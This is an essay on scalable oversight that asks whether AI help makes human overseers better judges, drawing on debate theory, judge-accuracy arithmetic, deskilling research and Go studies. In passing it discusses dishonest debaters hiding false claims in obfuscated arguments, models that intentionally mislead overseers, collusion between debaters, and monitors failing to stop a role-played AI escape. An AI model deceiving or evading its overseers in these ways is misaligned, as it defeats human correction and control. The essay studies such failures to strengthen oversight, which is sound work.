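# Can superhuman AI make its human overseers better judges?

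## The question and how to measure an answer

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are, and whose work they could not reliably evaluate on their own. The judge, or overseer, is the person who decides whether an AI's answer or action is right. Many of the proposed methods give the judge an AI helper. For example, two AI systems might argue opposite sides in front of the judge (debate), or an AI might list the flaws in a piece of work (critique). Such help might make people better at judging, or it might only teach them to rely on the helper. Much of the evidence on which happens comes from outside AI safety, from board games, clinics and offices.

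In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Their proof is an extreme case of the problem because nobody could judge it by reading it. It came as roughly 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Computers could check the proof because the code is in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. But Lean checks only the reasoning, so a flawless proof of a wrongly written statement would also pass, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) explains. People still had to judge whether the statement was written correctly, and in this case specialists had already vetted it. Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so people reviewing an AI's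 medical diagnosis or research plan must rely on their own judgement and whatever help they can get.

Researchers define scalable oversight in two ways that are easy to confuse. Amodei and colleagues, whose 2016 definition *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites, were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight, as when a reviewer could check any single answer but has time for only one in a hundred. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A reviewer of such a system could study one answer for a week and still not know whether it was right. Better judges would help with this second problem, which is a lack of ability rather than time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks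 from Automated AI Research* also reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production, so for now the evidence has to come from experiments and neighbouring fields.

Any such evidence needs ground truth, meaning an answer known to be right independently of both the judge and the AI being judged. A real overseer of a superhuman system would lack this. Bowman and colleagues describe that overseer as having a capable but untrustworthy AI and no straightforward way to be certain of any decision. They get around the problem by choosing tasks that are too hard for the participants but not for human experts, who take no part until they grade the result at the end.

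### What a game engine shows its user

Board games offer another way around this problem. A superhuman engine is a program, such as KataGo in Go or Stockfish in chess, that plays better than any person. In chess the gap is now too wide to measure properly. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, placing the engine on the human rating scale would require a person to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

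For a given chess position, Stockfish shows the move it ranks best and an evaluation. The evaluation is in pawns for historical reasons, but it now tracks winning chances. An evaluation of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means equal chances for both sides and, between engines, an almost certain draw. Go software shows much the same information on the board. PyPI's *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* describes a training program built on KataGo that marks candidate moves with dots, which are small when the uncertainty is high. The program also shows the predicted continuation after each move and the territory each side is likely to own.

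Stockfish's output does not include reasons. Even labels such as "blunder" are added afterwards by websites, using its numbers. The user learns that a move was poor and what would have been better, but has to work out why on their own. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) suggest that people can still learn this way, by repeatedly comparing their own choices with the engine's and revising the criteria they use to choose.

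The engine is useful to researchers because it can score every human decision, including those made before it existed. Few professions record every decision, and fewer still can establish afterwards what the right one was. Game archives hold every move of the important games. For each position a player faced, the engine estimates the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own best move. The difference shows how much the player's choice reduced the chance of winning. Choi and colleagues did this for 749,190 moves by 1,241 Go professionals in games from 2015 through 2019. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves from games going back to 1950, with KataGo simulating 10,000 game patterns for each. Choi and colleagues point out that players can't consult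 engines during professional matches, so these scores describe what the players could do by themselves.

Chess play can be measured similarly, in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The forum thread *I've always seen this whenever I play a game* reproduces an explanation from the website Lichess that the engine's top move loses no centipawns, and that the fewer a player loses per move, the stronger the play. Centipawn scores are specific to the program that produces them, according to seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, and Stockfish was once notorious for giving very high evaluations to positions with only a moderate advantage. Researchers who compare scores across studies therefore need to know which engine produced them.

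All evidence of this kind has two limits. First, players learn from the same engine that scores them, so a player who copied its habits without understanding them would still score well. KataGo's developer reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) that it learned only from games against itself. This helps a little, because its scores don't merely repeat human opinion, but they cannot settle whether KataGo itself has made a mistake. The second limit, which matters more for oversight, is that match records show people choosing moves, not considering an engine's suggestion and rejecting it.

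### Accuracy with help, skill without it, and errors caught

Discussions of whether AI "helps" people often mix up three measures, even though one can rise while another falls. Assisted accuracy is the share of cases a person judges correctly with AI help. Unaided skill is how well the same person performs without AI. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person rejects.

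*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes AI as an assistant, which improves results while it is present, from AI as an instructor, which leaves the person more capable after it is gone. Its example is a pocket calculator, which makes sums faster and raises assisted accuracy, though the user's unaided skill may decline from lack of practice.

Neither measurement shows what the user does when the calculator is wrong. To find out, researchers have to make it wrong on purpose. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator programmed to display false answers to certain problems. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it showed 60 instead of 52. The researchers recorded whether a student entered the correct answer anyway, or at least retyped the problem. Here, entering the correct answer counts as a catch, while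 retyping the problem is only a sign of suspicion.

Microsoft Research's *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI* draws a distinction similar to the assistant–instructor split. It compares some AI tools to steroids, which improve performance now but leave the athlete worse off later, others to good running shoes, and the best to a coach. In the terms above, steroids raise assisted accuracy but lower unaided skill, shoes raise assisted accuracy, and a coach raises unaided skill. The analogy has no equivalent of the catch rate, because it doesn't cover tools that sometimes mislead their users, as an overseer's AI might. Bowman and colleagues expressly include models that mislead people intentionally among the cases oversight must handle.

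### The arithmetic of a human check

For yes/no questions a short formula connects these quantities. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The judge sees each answer and accepts or rejects it. Let *c* be the catch rate, and let *f* be the false rejection rate, the share of the AI's right answers that the judge rejects. The judge ends up correct by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, so

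assisted accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers and catches 30% of its errors, assisted accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, which is worse than the AI's 0.90 alone. (The numbers in this section are illustrative.) If the judge catches 60% of the errors, assisted accuracy rises to 0.915. The judge improves accuracy only when the share of answers that are errors the judge catches, (1 − *a*)*c*, is larger than the share that are right answers the judge rejects, *af*. Here, that requires a catch rate above 0.45.

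The threshold climbs steeply as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors left to catch and more right answers to spoil. With the false rejection rate held at 5%:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Catch rate above which the judge adds accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | none is high enough |

In the last row even a judge who caught every error would do harm, unless the false rejection rate fell to about 1%.

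Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build on the same formula in different notation. A judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones rejects both at the same rate, so *c* equals *f*, and can never be expected to beat the AI. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who accepts 70% of its answers at random will be correct in only 58% of cases. The paper also shows that judges with the same accuracy can have very different catch rates. Suppose that AI gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. One judge rejects all 30 wrong answers and 40 of the right ones, while another accepts all 30 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones. Both are correct 60 times, but the first judge's catch rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

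Agreement with the AI is an even worse measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who simply go along with an accurate system will perform well. They catch none of its errors, but nobody will notice until it makes one.

The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, as it does on a yes/no question. On an open question, the judge must still find a better answer, so the second term must be multiplied by the chance of finding one. If the judge only has to block a bad action, rejection may be enough. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If accepting a wrong answer does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, the break-even catch rate in the first example falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so even a weak judge may be well worth having where accepting a wrong answer would be disastrous.

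### What would count as better judges, and what as dependence

Exposure to AI has made people better judges if they afterwards perform better with the AI switched off, or if they reject more of its wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. The limit on rejecting right answers is needed because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Higher assisted accuracy is not enough, because it can rise when the AI improves and the judge gets worse. Suppose the AI in the first example improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, while the judge grows complacent and goes from catching 60% of its errors to catching 30%. Assisted accuracy rises from 91.5% to 91.75%, even though it used to be higher than the AI's own accuracy and is now lower.

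Dependence can take the form of deskilling, a fall in unaided skill after a period of working with AI, or over-reliance, which is accepting AI output that one could have recognised as wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists cognitive deskilling among the risks of over-reliance on language models, but a person can have either problem without the other. For example, a doctor whose skills are intact may still accept a bad recommendation. To show deskilling, a study has to compare people's unaided skill over time, or with that of similar people who worked without AI.

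Over-reliance is harder to define, and researchers use the term differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses it to mean accepting incorrect advice, whether or not the person could have known better. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to anyone who accepts the AI's answers more often than the AI is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person answers correctly alone, then switches after seeing wrong advice. This stricter test is closer to what matters for oversight, and it gives direct evidence that the person could have known better. It does not cover cases where the first answer and the advice agree. Schoeffer and colleagues also note that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include one.

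For oversight, the most important measure should be the catch rate, interpreted alongside the false rejection rate. Unaided skill also matters, partly because the AI may be unavailable and partly because skill seems likely to help people notice errors, though that second reason is an assumption that needs testing. Professional Go players improved after superhuman engines appeared, but a stronger player may still be unable to tell when the engine has blundered.

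*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that effective oversight depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability to identify them. If a new system makes fewer and subtler mistakes than the old one, the catch rate can drop even though nobody has become a worse judge. A fair test of whether people have improved would therefore give them the same set of errors before and after. Testing whether they have improved enough to supervise the latest system requires that system's own errors.

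## What oversight schemes assume about the human judge

Four of the best-known proposals for AI-assisted oversight are debate, critique, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. They rely on human judgement at different points and differ in how good it has to be. Some require people to keep getting better at judging with the AI's help, but none requires their unaided judgement to improve.

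### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a person. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The person then picks the debater who gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

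Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska. The second says Bali, and the judge prefers it because it is warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument and relies on the debaters to steer it to the point that matters most.

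The scheme works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. If it is harder, even a weak judge could settle much harder questions than it could answer alone. They illustrate this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, in which a simple algorithm that must run in a reasonable (polynomial) time replaces the human judge. Working alone, the algorithm can solve the class of problems called P. If a stronger system supplies answers for it to check, it can handle the larger class NP. If it judges long debates between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, which contains both and includes perfect play in many board games.

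In Go, for example, a novice can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out and then count the score. The novice reaches a sound verdict without getting better at Go.

Debate therefore needs a judge who is good enough, but not necessarily one who improves. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the AI's ability limits what debate can do. They don't know whether people are above that threshold. One worry is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If people fall below the threshold, Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as majority votes, selecting better judges, clearer instructions, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. People might also learn to judge better through teaching or practice, they note, but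 the scheme doesn't depend on it.

"AI safety via debate" acknowledges that the judge's job could become strange. In one example, two AIs argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others that both accept. A careful reader could check that without knowing what a "free functor" is, but the paper leaves open whether people are good at such checks. In its only formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. Shown six pixels of a handwritten digit, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels.

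Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that whether people judge debates well is an empirical question, and that researchers could start testing it immediately by having people play the debaters. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) cite them on how human biases make it uncertain whether true arguments will win. Ideally, the judge would start neutral and not know which answer the AI favours. But Recchia and colleagues point out that people hired to evaluate an AI may well assume it is highly competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them.

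### Critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling

In critique, the AI lists possible flaws, and the human judge decides which are real and whether they matter. The list saves the judge much of the searching. Irving and colleagues note that a flaw may itself be too hard to judge, and that a claimed flaw may contain mistakes that somebody has to point out. In a debate, the opponent would do that. In plain critique the judge has to, so an invented flaw that sounds plausible can lead the judge to reject a right answer. If the critic misses a real flaw, the judge has to find it without help. As the work gets harder, the judge must be able to follow harder criticisms.

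*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification. A person starts with a question too hard to answer directly, such as whether a company should build a factory on a certain site. The person splits it into easier questions about costs, permits and workers, and combines the AI's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes how the AI is then trained to imitate what the person and the AI produced together. The improved AI helps with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

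In amplification, a person splits the question into sub-questions and combines the answers. The person's skill at this doesn't have to improve from one round to the next, because the AI is what improves, but it has to be good enough at the start. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can still work when no human could find the right sub-questions, whereas the basic form of amplification can't. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on algorithmic tasks, which provide little evidence about how well people would split questions.

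*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modelling, in which a system learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and an AI agent then trains to score well by that learned standard. Recursive reward modelling extends this to harder tasks. As *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and trained agents then help people give feedback to the next one. For example, a person assessing a plan for a drug trial might have one trained agent check the statistics and another look for similar trials, and then give an overall verdict.

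This scheme needs people's accuracy with AI help to rise with each generation of AI, but their unaided skill can stay the same or even fall. That makes the scheme especially likely to leave people dependent on their AI helpers. After several generations, a person without the helpers might be unable to assess the newest system, and a helper's unnoticed mistake could affect the feedback that trains its successor. Recchia and colleagues call the general problem a "dependency trap". People want AI to extend their abilities where their own judgement is unreliable, but they need that same judgement to know whether the AI is still reliable.

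### How small the judge's task can become

Much recent theory about debate tries to reduce the judge's part further. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge must read. In their method, one AI writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits, far less than a typical sentence contains.

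The second AI can easily point to the wrong step only if it can find it. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so difficult that an honest opponent can't locate the false one, even if both can tell that one of them is false. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments as well as in theory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks the question into claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and loses if it can't find a bad one.

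The method accepts only arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, so it rejects some true arguments along with the false ones. In effect, it maintains the catch rate by allowing a higher false rejection rate.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose an AI says a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers on the subject support it. If no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supportive are false entries. An opponent who picks one listed paper at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry, and eleven picks give about a 96% chance. If the AI had instead claimed support from 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could overturn the majority, and the opponent would have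 to check all fifty. Under the protocol, an AI that offers such a fragile argument loses. Otherwise the debate moves to the claim the opponent picked and breaks it down again, until a person can judge what remains.

Debate theory has so far treated human judgement as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats judgement this way can do substantially better than theirs on these problems. Further progress would therefore require theorists to assume something about how people judge.

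*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second AI, but it requires the person to have a description of the computation the AI should carry out. It leaves open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do. A superhuman AI would be most useful for those tasks, and an overseer would most need help with them.

### When the judge makes mistakes

As the accuracy formula showed, a better AI leaves the judge less room for mistakes. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a judge who catches every error but wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers ends up with an assisted accuracy of 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.951, which raises the error rate from 2% to 4.9%. A judge who catches only 60% of the errors would have to wrongly reject no more than about 1.2% of the right answers to avoid lowering accuracy. A judge whose skill stays the same can also go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. One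 who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers raises accuracy while the AI is right less than about 92% of the time and lowers it after that.

A careful judge can still reject 5% of true claims. Suppose a reviewer accepts a claim only if it passes five checks, and carries out each one correctly 99% of the time. If any mistake leads to rejection, a true claim passes all five only about 95% of the time. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one by mistake. This trade-off is central to the theory in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), which, unlike most theory of debate, allows for the person getting a check wrong.

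In one example, a false claim passes a properly executed check 20% of the time, and the reviewer executes checks correctly about 98% of the time, slightly less often as the review goes on. The aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any review of two to eleven checks achieves this. Fewer checks could let too many false claims through, and more could reject too many true ones.

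In this theory, a reviewer's chance of doing a check correctly rises with their effort and expertise and falls with the amount they have to keep in mind. Splitting a long review into small checks divides the same effort among them, so it helps only if the checks are easier by enough to make up for that. Zhang and colleagues assumed these relationships and didn't measure them in people.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap in ability grows, using AI models as both overseers and overseen. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of 400 points there means the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, even with the best number of intermediate AI overseers:

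| Task for the overseer | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a deliberately planted fault in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, on the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This suggests that improving the judge could help, at least when both debaters argue honestly against each other and don't collude.

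A better procedure can partly compensate for a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened AI judge came close to the results of a stronger one when the first debater had an extra turn to reply. But the weakened judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on, at about the same rate as the stronger judge's. It is doubtful whether such results apply to people, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a difference between human and AI judges.

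### Would the help make judges stronger or weaker?

The best argument that AI makes its overseers better judges starts from the fact that checking work can be much easier than producing it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip, which few people could program but anyone can judge. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than at scrutinising their own. An AI that breaks a hard question into easy ones gives people more chances to use that ability. It might also teach them what to look for. A reviewer who has seen an AI critic find the same kind of statistical error twenty times may start checking for it unprompted.

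Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied AI judges that had no reference answer and heard from only one AI. It concluded that when verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, using a larger or more varied judge doesn't make supervision trustworthy. Its remedy is for the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which requires a judge who can produce a decent answer.

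Help can also improve verdicts without improving the judge's reasoning. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate has done well in experiments where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Its advantage over a single AI adviser was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Judges who do better because they were shown the relevant passage have gained information, but they may be no better at judging the next case.

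In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that help weakens people, using the operators of automated industrial plants as her example. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may have to handle an emergency as a near-beginner. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would never acquire. And if the machine makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do, the person watching has no good basis for overruling it.

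How far this applies to oversight depends on what the judge practises. Bainbridge's operators stopped controlling the plant, whereas an overseer goes on judging, so some of the relevant skill stays in use. But the better a scheme works, the less the judge may have to do. In an example from the 2025 work on obfuscated arguments, one AI writes a large change to a program and another looks for bugs. Their dispute narrows until the person only has to check which version of a software library is in use. This narrowing lets debate work with an ordinary judge, but someone who settles a hundred such disputes practises looking up version numbers and learns little about reviewing code.

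### The temptation to skip learning

Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model the worry about lost practice economically in *Taking the Easy Way Out*. In each period, a junior researcher chooses between a quick project that pays off now and a long one that pays more in the next period. Skilled researchers always succeed. Unskilled ones succeed with probability *p*ₙ if they work alone and with a higher probability *p*ₐ if they give the work to an AI, but they can become skilled by the next period only if they work alone.

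People with perfect self-control would use the AI only when the gain outweighed the lost learning, so having it available could never hurt them. The model therefore adds a penalty for resisting temptation, α(τ − *r*)², where τ is the largest immediate payoff on offer, *r* is the immediate payoff of what the person chooses, and α measures how severe the self-control problem is. AI raises τ for the unskilled because it makes a quick success more likely. This makes the long project harder to stick to, even for someone who never uses the AI.

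A researcher may hand a long project to the AI and learn nothing from it, or may abandon the long project for a quick one that the AI does. Some researchers switch to quick projects without using the AI, because having the AI available makes the long project too hard to stick with.

Surprisingly, AI can also lead people to become more skilled. In an illustrative case, *p*ₙ = 0.5, *p*ₐ = 0.8 and α = 3.7, and a quick success is worth 1 and a long one 4 after discounting. Without AI, an unskilled researcher who pursues the long project gets 4 × 0.5 − 3.7 × 0.5² = 1.075 per period. A skilled researcher is certain of a quick success at any time, and resisting it would reduce their payoff by 3.7, so they take it and get 1. The unskilled researcher is therefore better off staying unskilled.

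Once AI is available, a researcher who stays unskilled faces a greater temptation, which is to get a quick success with its help. Using it gets the researcher at most 4 × 0.8 − 3.7 × 0.8², or about 0.83. Becoming skilled gets them 1, which is now the better option, so a patient enough researcher will work alone to become skilled. They end up more skilled but worse off than if AI had never appeared, because it makes staying unskilled less pleasant without making skill more rewarding.

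Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, so that people learn the work before they get the AI. But their model assumes that a skilled person outperforms the AI and so has no reason to use it. If the AI outperformed everyone, as a superhuman AI would, most of the model's reward for becoming skilled would disappear, unless employers paid people specifically to judge the AI's work. The model also treats all AI use alike, so it can't show what happens when the AI acts as a tutor.

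### When a judge could learn from a stronger AI

These arguments suggest five conditions for expecting a judge to learn from a stronger AI.

1. The judge later finds out the ground truth. Otherwise, practice may only make them more confident, or teach them which arguments they find persuasive. A debate ends with the judge's own verdict, which can't tell them whether they were right.

2. The AI is an honest teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that explanations optimised to sound plausible can mislead people. A judge who learns from such explanations could become worse at spotting errors, particularly those the AI tends to make.

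3. The judge regularly works without the AI. Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because they stopped using it, and in Fudenberg and Levine's model only unaided work builds skill. Practice also has to resemble the judgement the person may one day need to make, so settling tiny disputes may not be enough.

4. The judge has a motive to learn. Someone whose pay depends on getting through many cases will do well by agreeing with an AI that is nearly always right. Learning to find its rare errors takes effort, and the reward may never come unless somebody checks.

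5. The task stays still long enough to learn. The rules of Go don't change when a stronger engine appears, so a player can spend years studying the same game. An overseer who has learned to recognise one model's mistakes may find that its successor makes different ones.

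## Professional Go before and after superhuman engines

Professional Go comes close to meeting all five conditions. Players find out who won every game, and developers train Go engines to win, not to persuade people. Players have to compete without engines, so official games show their unaided skill. Prize money rewards improvement, and the game doesn't change. If people can learn from a superhuman AI to make better decisions, the improvement should appear in professional Go.

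The engines also arrived suddenly. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Professionals couldn't use AlphaGo, but in 2017 other developers released free programs that were stronger than any person.

### Decision quality since 1950

Shin and colleagues used KataGo to score each of the 5.8 million moves they studied. The score, called the Decision Quality Index, is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance that the move gave up compared with KataGo's best move. If KataGo's best move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player's move scores 97.

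The researchers took each player's median score for each year and separated the effect of the year from lasting differences between players. Otherwise, the average might rise only because stronger players had replaced weaker ones. They found little change from 1950 to 2016, which surprised them, and then a clear rise after 2016 and 2017. Judged by KataGo's standard, professionals improved more in a few years with engines than in the previous 66 years of studying each other's games.

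The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and the gain per move looks small, about 0.6 percentage points. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who blogs under that pseudonym, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data suggest engines have had a minimal effect on human performance. But each player makes about 30 of those 60 moves, so the gains could add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved. That lead would be worth less between two people than KataGo estimates, because its estimates assume strong play from then on and people make larger mistakes in the middle of the game.

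Shin and colleagues also asked whether players were trying new ideas. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not played before in their records. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so the earlier the new move, the higher the score. The index rose sharply after superhuman AI arrived, even though it should drift down over time as each game adds to the stock of known sequences.

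A regression then compared these novel moves with all the others, before and after the engines. It allowed for differences between players and between stages of the opening. The table gives the results in points on the quality index, relative to other moves before AI:

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be noticeably worse than other moves but are now almost as good. They improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as other moves.

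The paper's title says AI improves decisions "by increasing novelty", which is a stronger claim than this regression can support. A game has only one novel move by this definition, or about one in 60. An extra half point on one move in 60 adds less than 0.01 to an average gain of about 0.6. Novel moves might still matter if they lead to positions that players then handle better, but the regression doesn't test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

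### Could players have memorised the engine's moves?

Someone who has only memorised an AI's answers can't judge a question they haven't seen. Shin and colleagues therefore ran five tests of whether memorisation alone could explain their results.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves also rose, so copying KataGo's first choices can't fully explain the improvement. Players may still have memorised good moves that KataGo ranked second, or moves that a different engine ranked first.

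Another test looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games no longer match any sequence in the records, so players can't have memorised the best move for that exact position. Move quality still rose, so players weren't only repeating whole openings from memory. But they also learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, and if each one runs to eight moves, four corners account for 32. At move 25, a player may be following a memorised corner sequence even though the full board position is new. This is less likely to explain gains at move 45.

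The researchers also examined how players replied when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. These replies improved too, so players must have learned more than that one sequence. Some of the replies could still have come from memory, because well-prepared players also study an opponent's likely departures.

The last two tests examined whether players were just copying engines, since a player can look original by being the first to use an engine's new move in a tournament. Novelty still rose when the researchers counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose when they added 600,000 moves from simulated games between AI players to the records, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that any sequence copied from those games would not count as new. The simulations can't cover everything that professionals saw in private study, but they make simple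 copying a poor explanation for the trend.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the only cause of the gain. It could still account for a large part, and their tests don't estimate how much.

### Fewer and smaller mistakes

Choi and colleagues (*Strategic Management Journal*, 2025) found a similar improvement when they used a different engine, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves from each of 24,973 games. They compared play before and after February 2017, when an update made Leela, a free program, stronger than the best professionals. Before the update, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The 2021 draft reported the same figures from a slightly larger sample.

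Much of the improvement came from avoiding bad moves. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's chance of winning fell by at least ten percentage points from one of their moves to the next. In their 2021 draft, players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and their largest drop in a game was 4 to 7 points smaller.

Professionals at every level improved, and the weaker ones gained most. Younger players also gained more than older ones. In the draft, players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than their elders, and players under 20 improved most. This advantage came mostly in the opening. It averaged 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.053 over the first 180, and the first 30 moves alone account for 0.035 of that 0.053.

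Choi and colleagues suggest two reasons why engines improve opening play the most. Players face the most uncertainty in the opening, so they can learn more from an engine there. They also get more practice at it. Someone who plays 100 training games against an engine will see similar openings 100 times, but may meet each middle-game position only once. An overseer whose cases rarely repeat might learn as slowly as a player does in the middle game.

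### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

Professionals could study AlphaGo's games for more than a year before they had a comparable engine. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used this delay to examine what players needed in order to learn. It again used Leela Zero, this time to score 1.3 million moves made by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020.

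AlphaGo gave players only its moves. They could replay its matches and, from May 2017, 50 games it had played against itself, but they had to argue among themselves about why it had played as it did. Leela Zero, released in October 2017, worked with study tools that let players enter positions from their own games and see the engine's analysis. A player who doubted the engine's move could try another and see how much worse the engine rated it.

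In the first 50 moves, the gap between players and the engine hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed clearly after Leela Zero came out. Play between moves 51 and 140 showed no improvement in either period.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning process and not from its actions alone. That overstates what the tools provide, which is only numbers and continuations, without reasons. A more modest reading is that players improved once they could check their own decisions with an engine and get immediate feedback. Even that isn't certain, because by late 2017 they had also had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. The timing also doesn't quite match Choi and colleagues' draft, which shows play improving straight after the Leela update of February 2017, when the Korean data show little change. The two studies used different players and different numbers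 of moves, which may explain the discrepancy.

If the modest reading is right, people will learn little from an oversight scheme that shows them only an AI's verdicts, but they might learn more from one that lets them test their own alternatives.

### Convergence on a few openings

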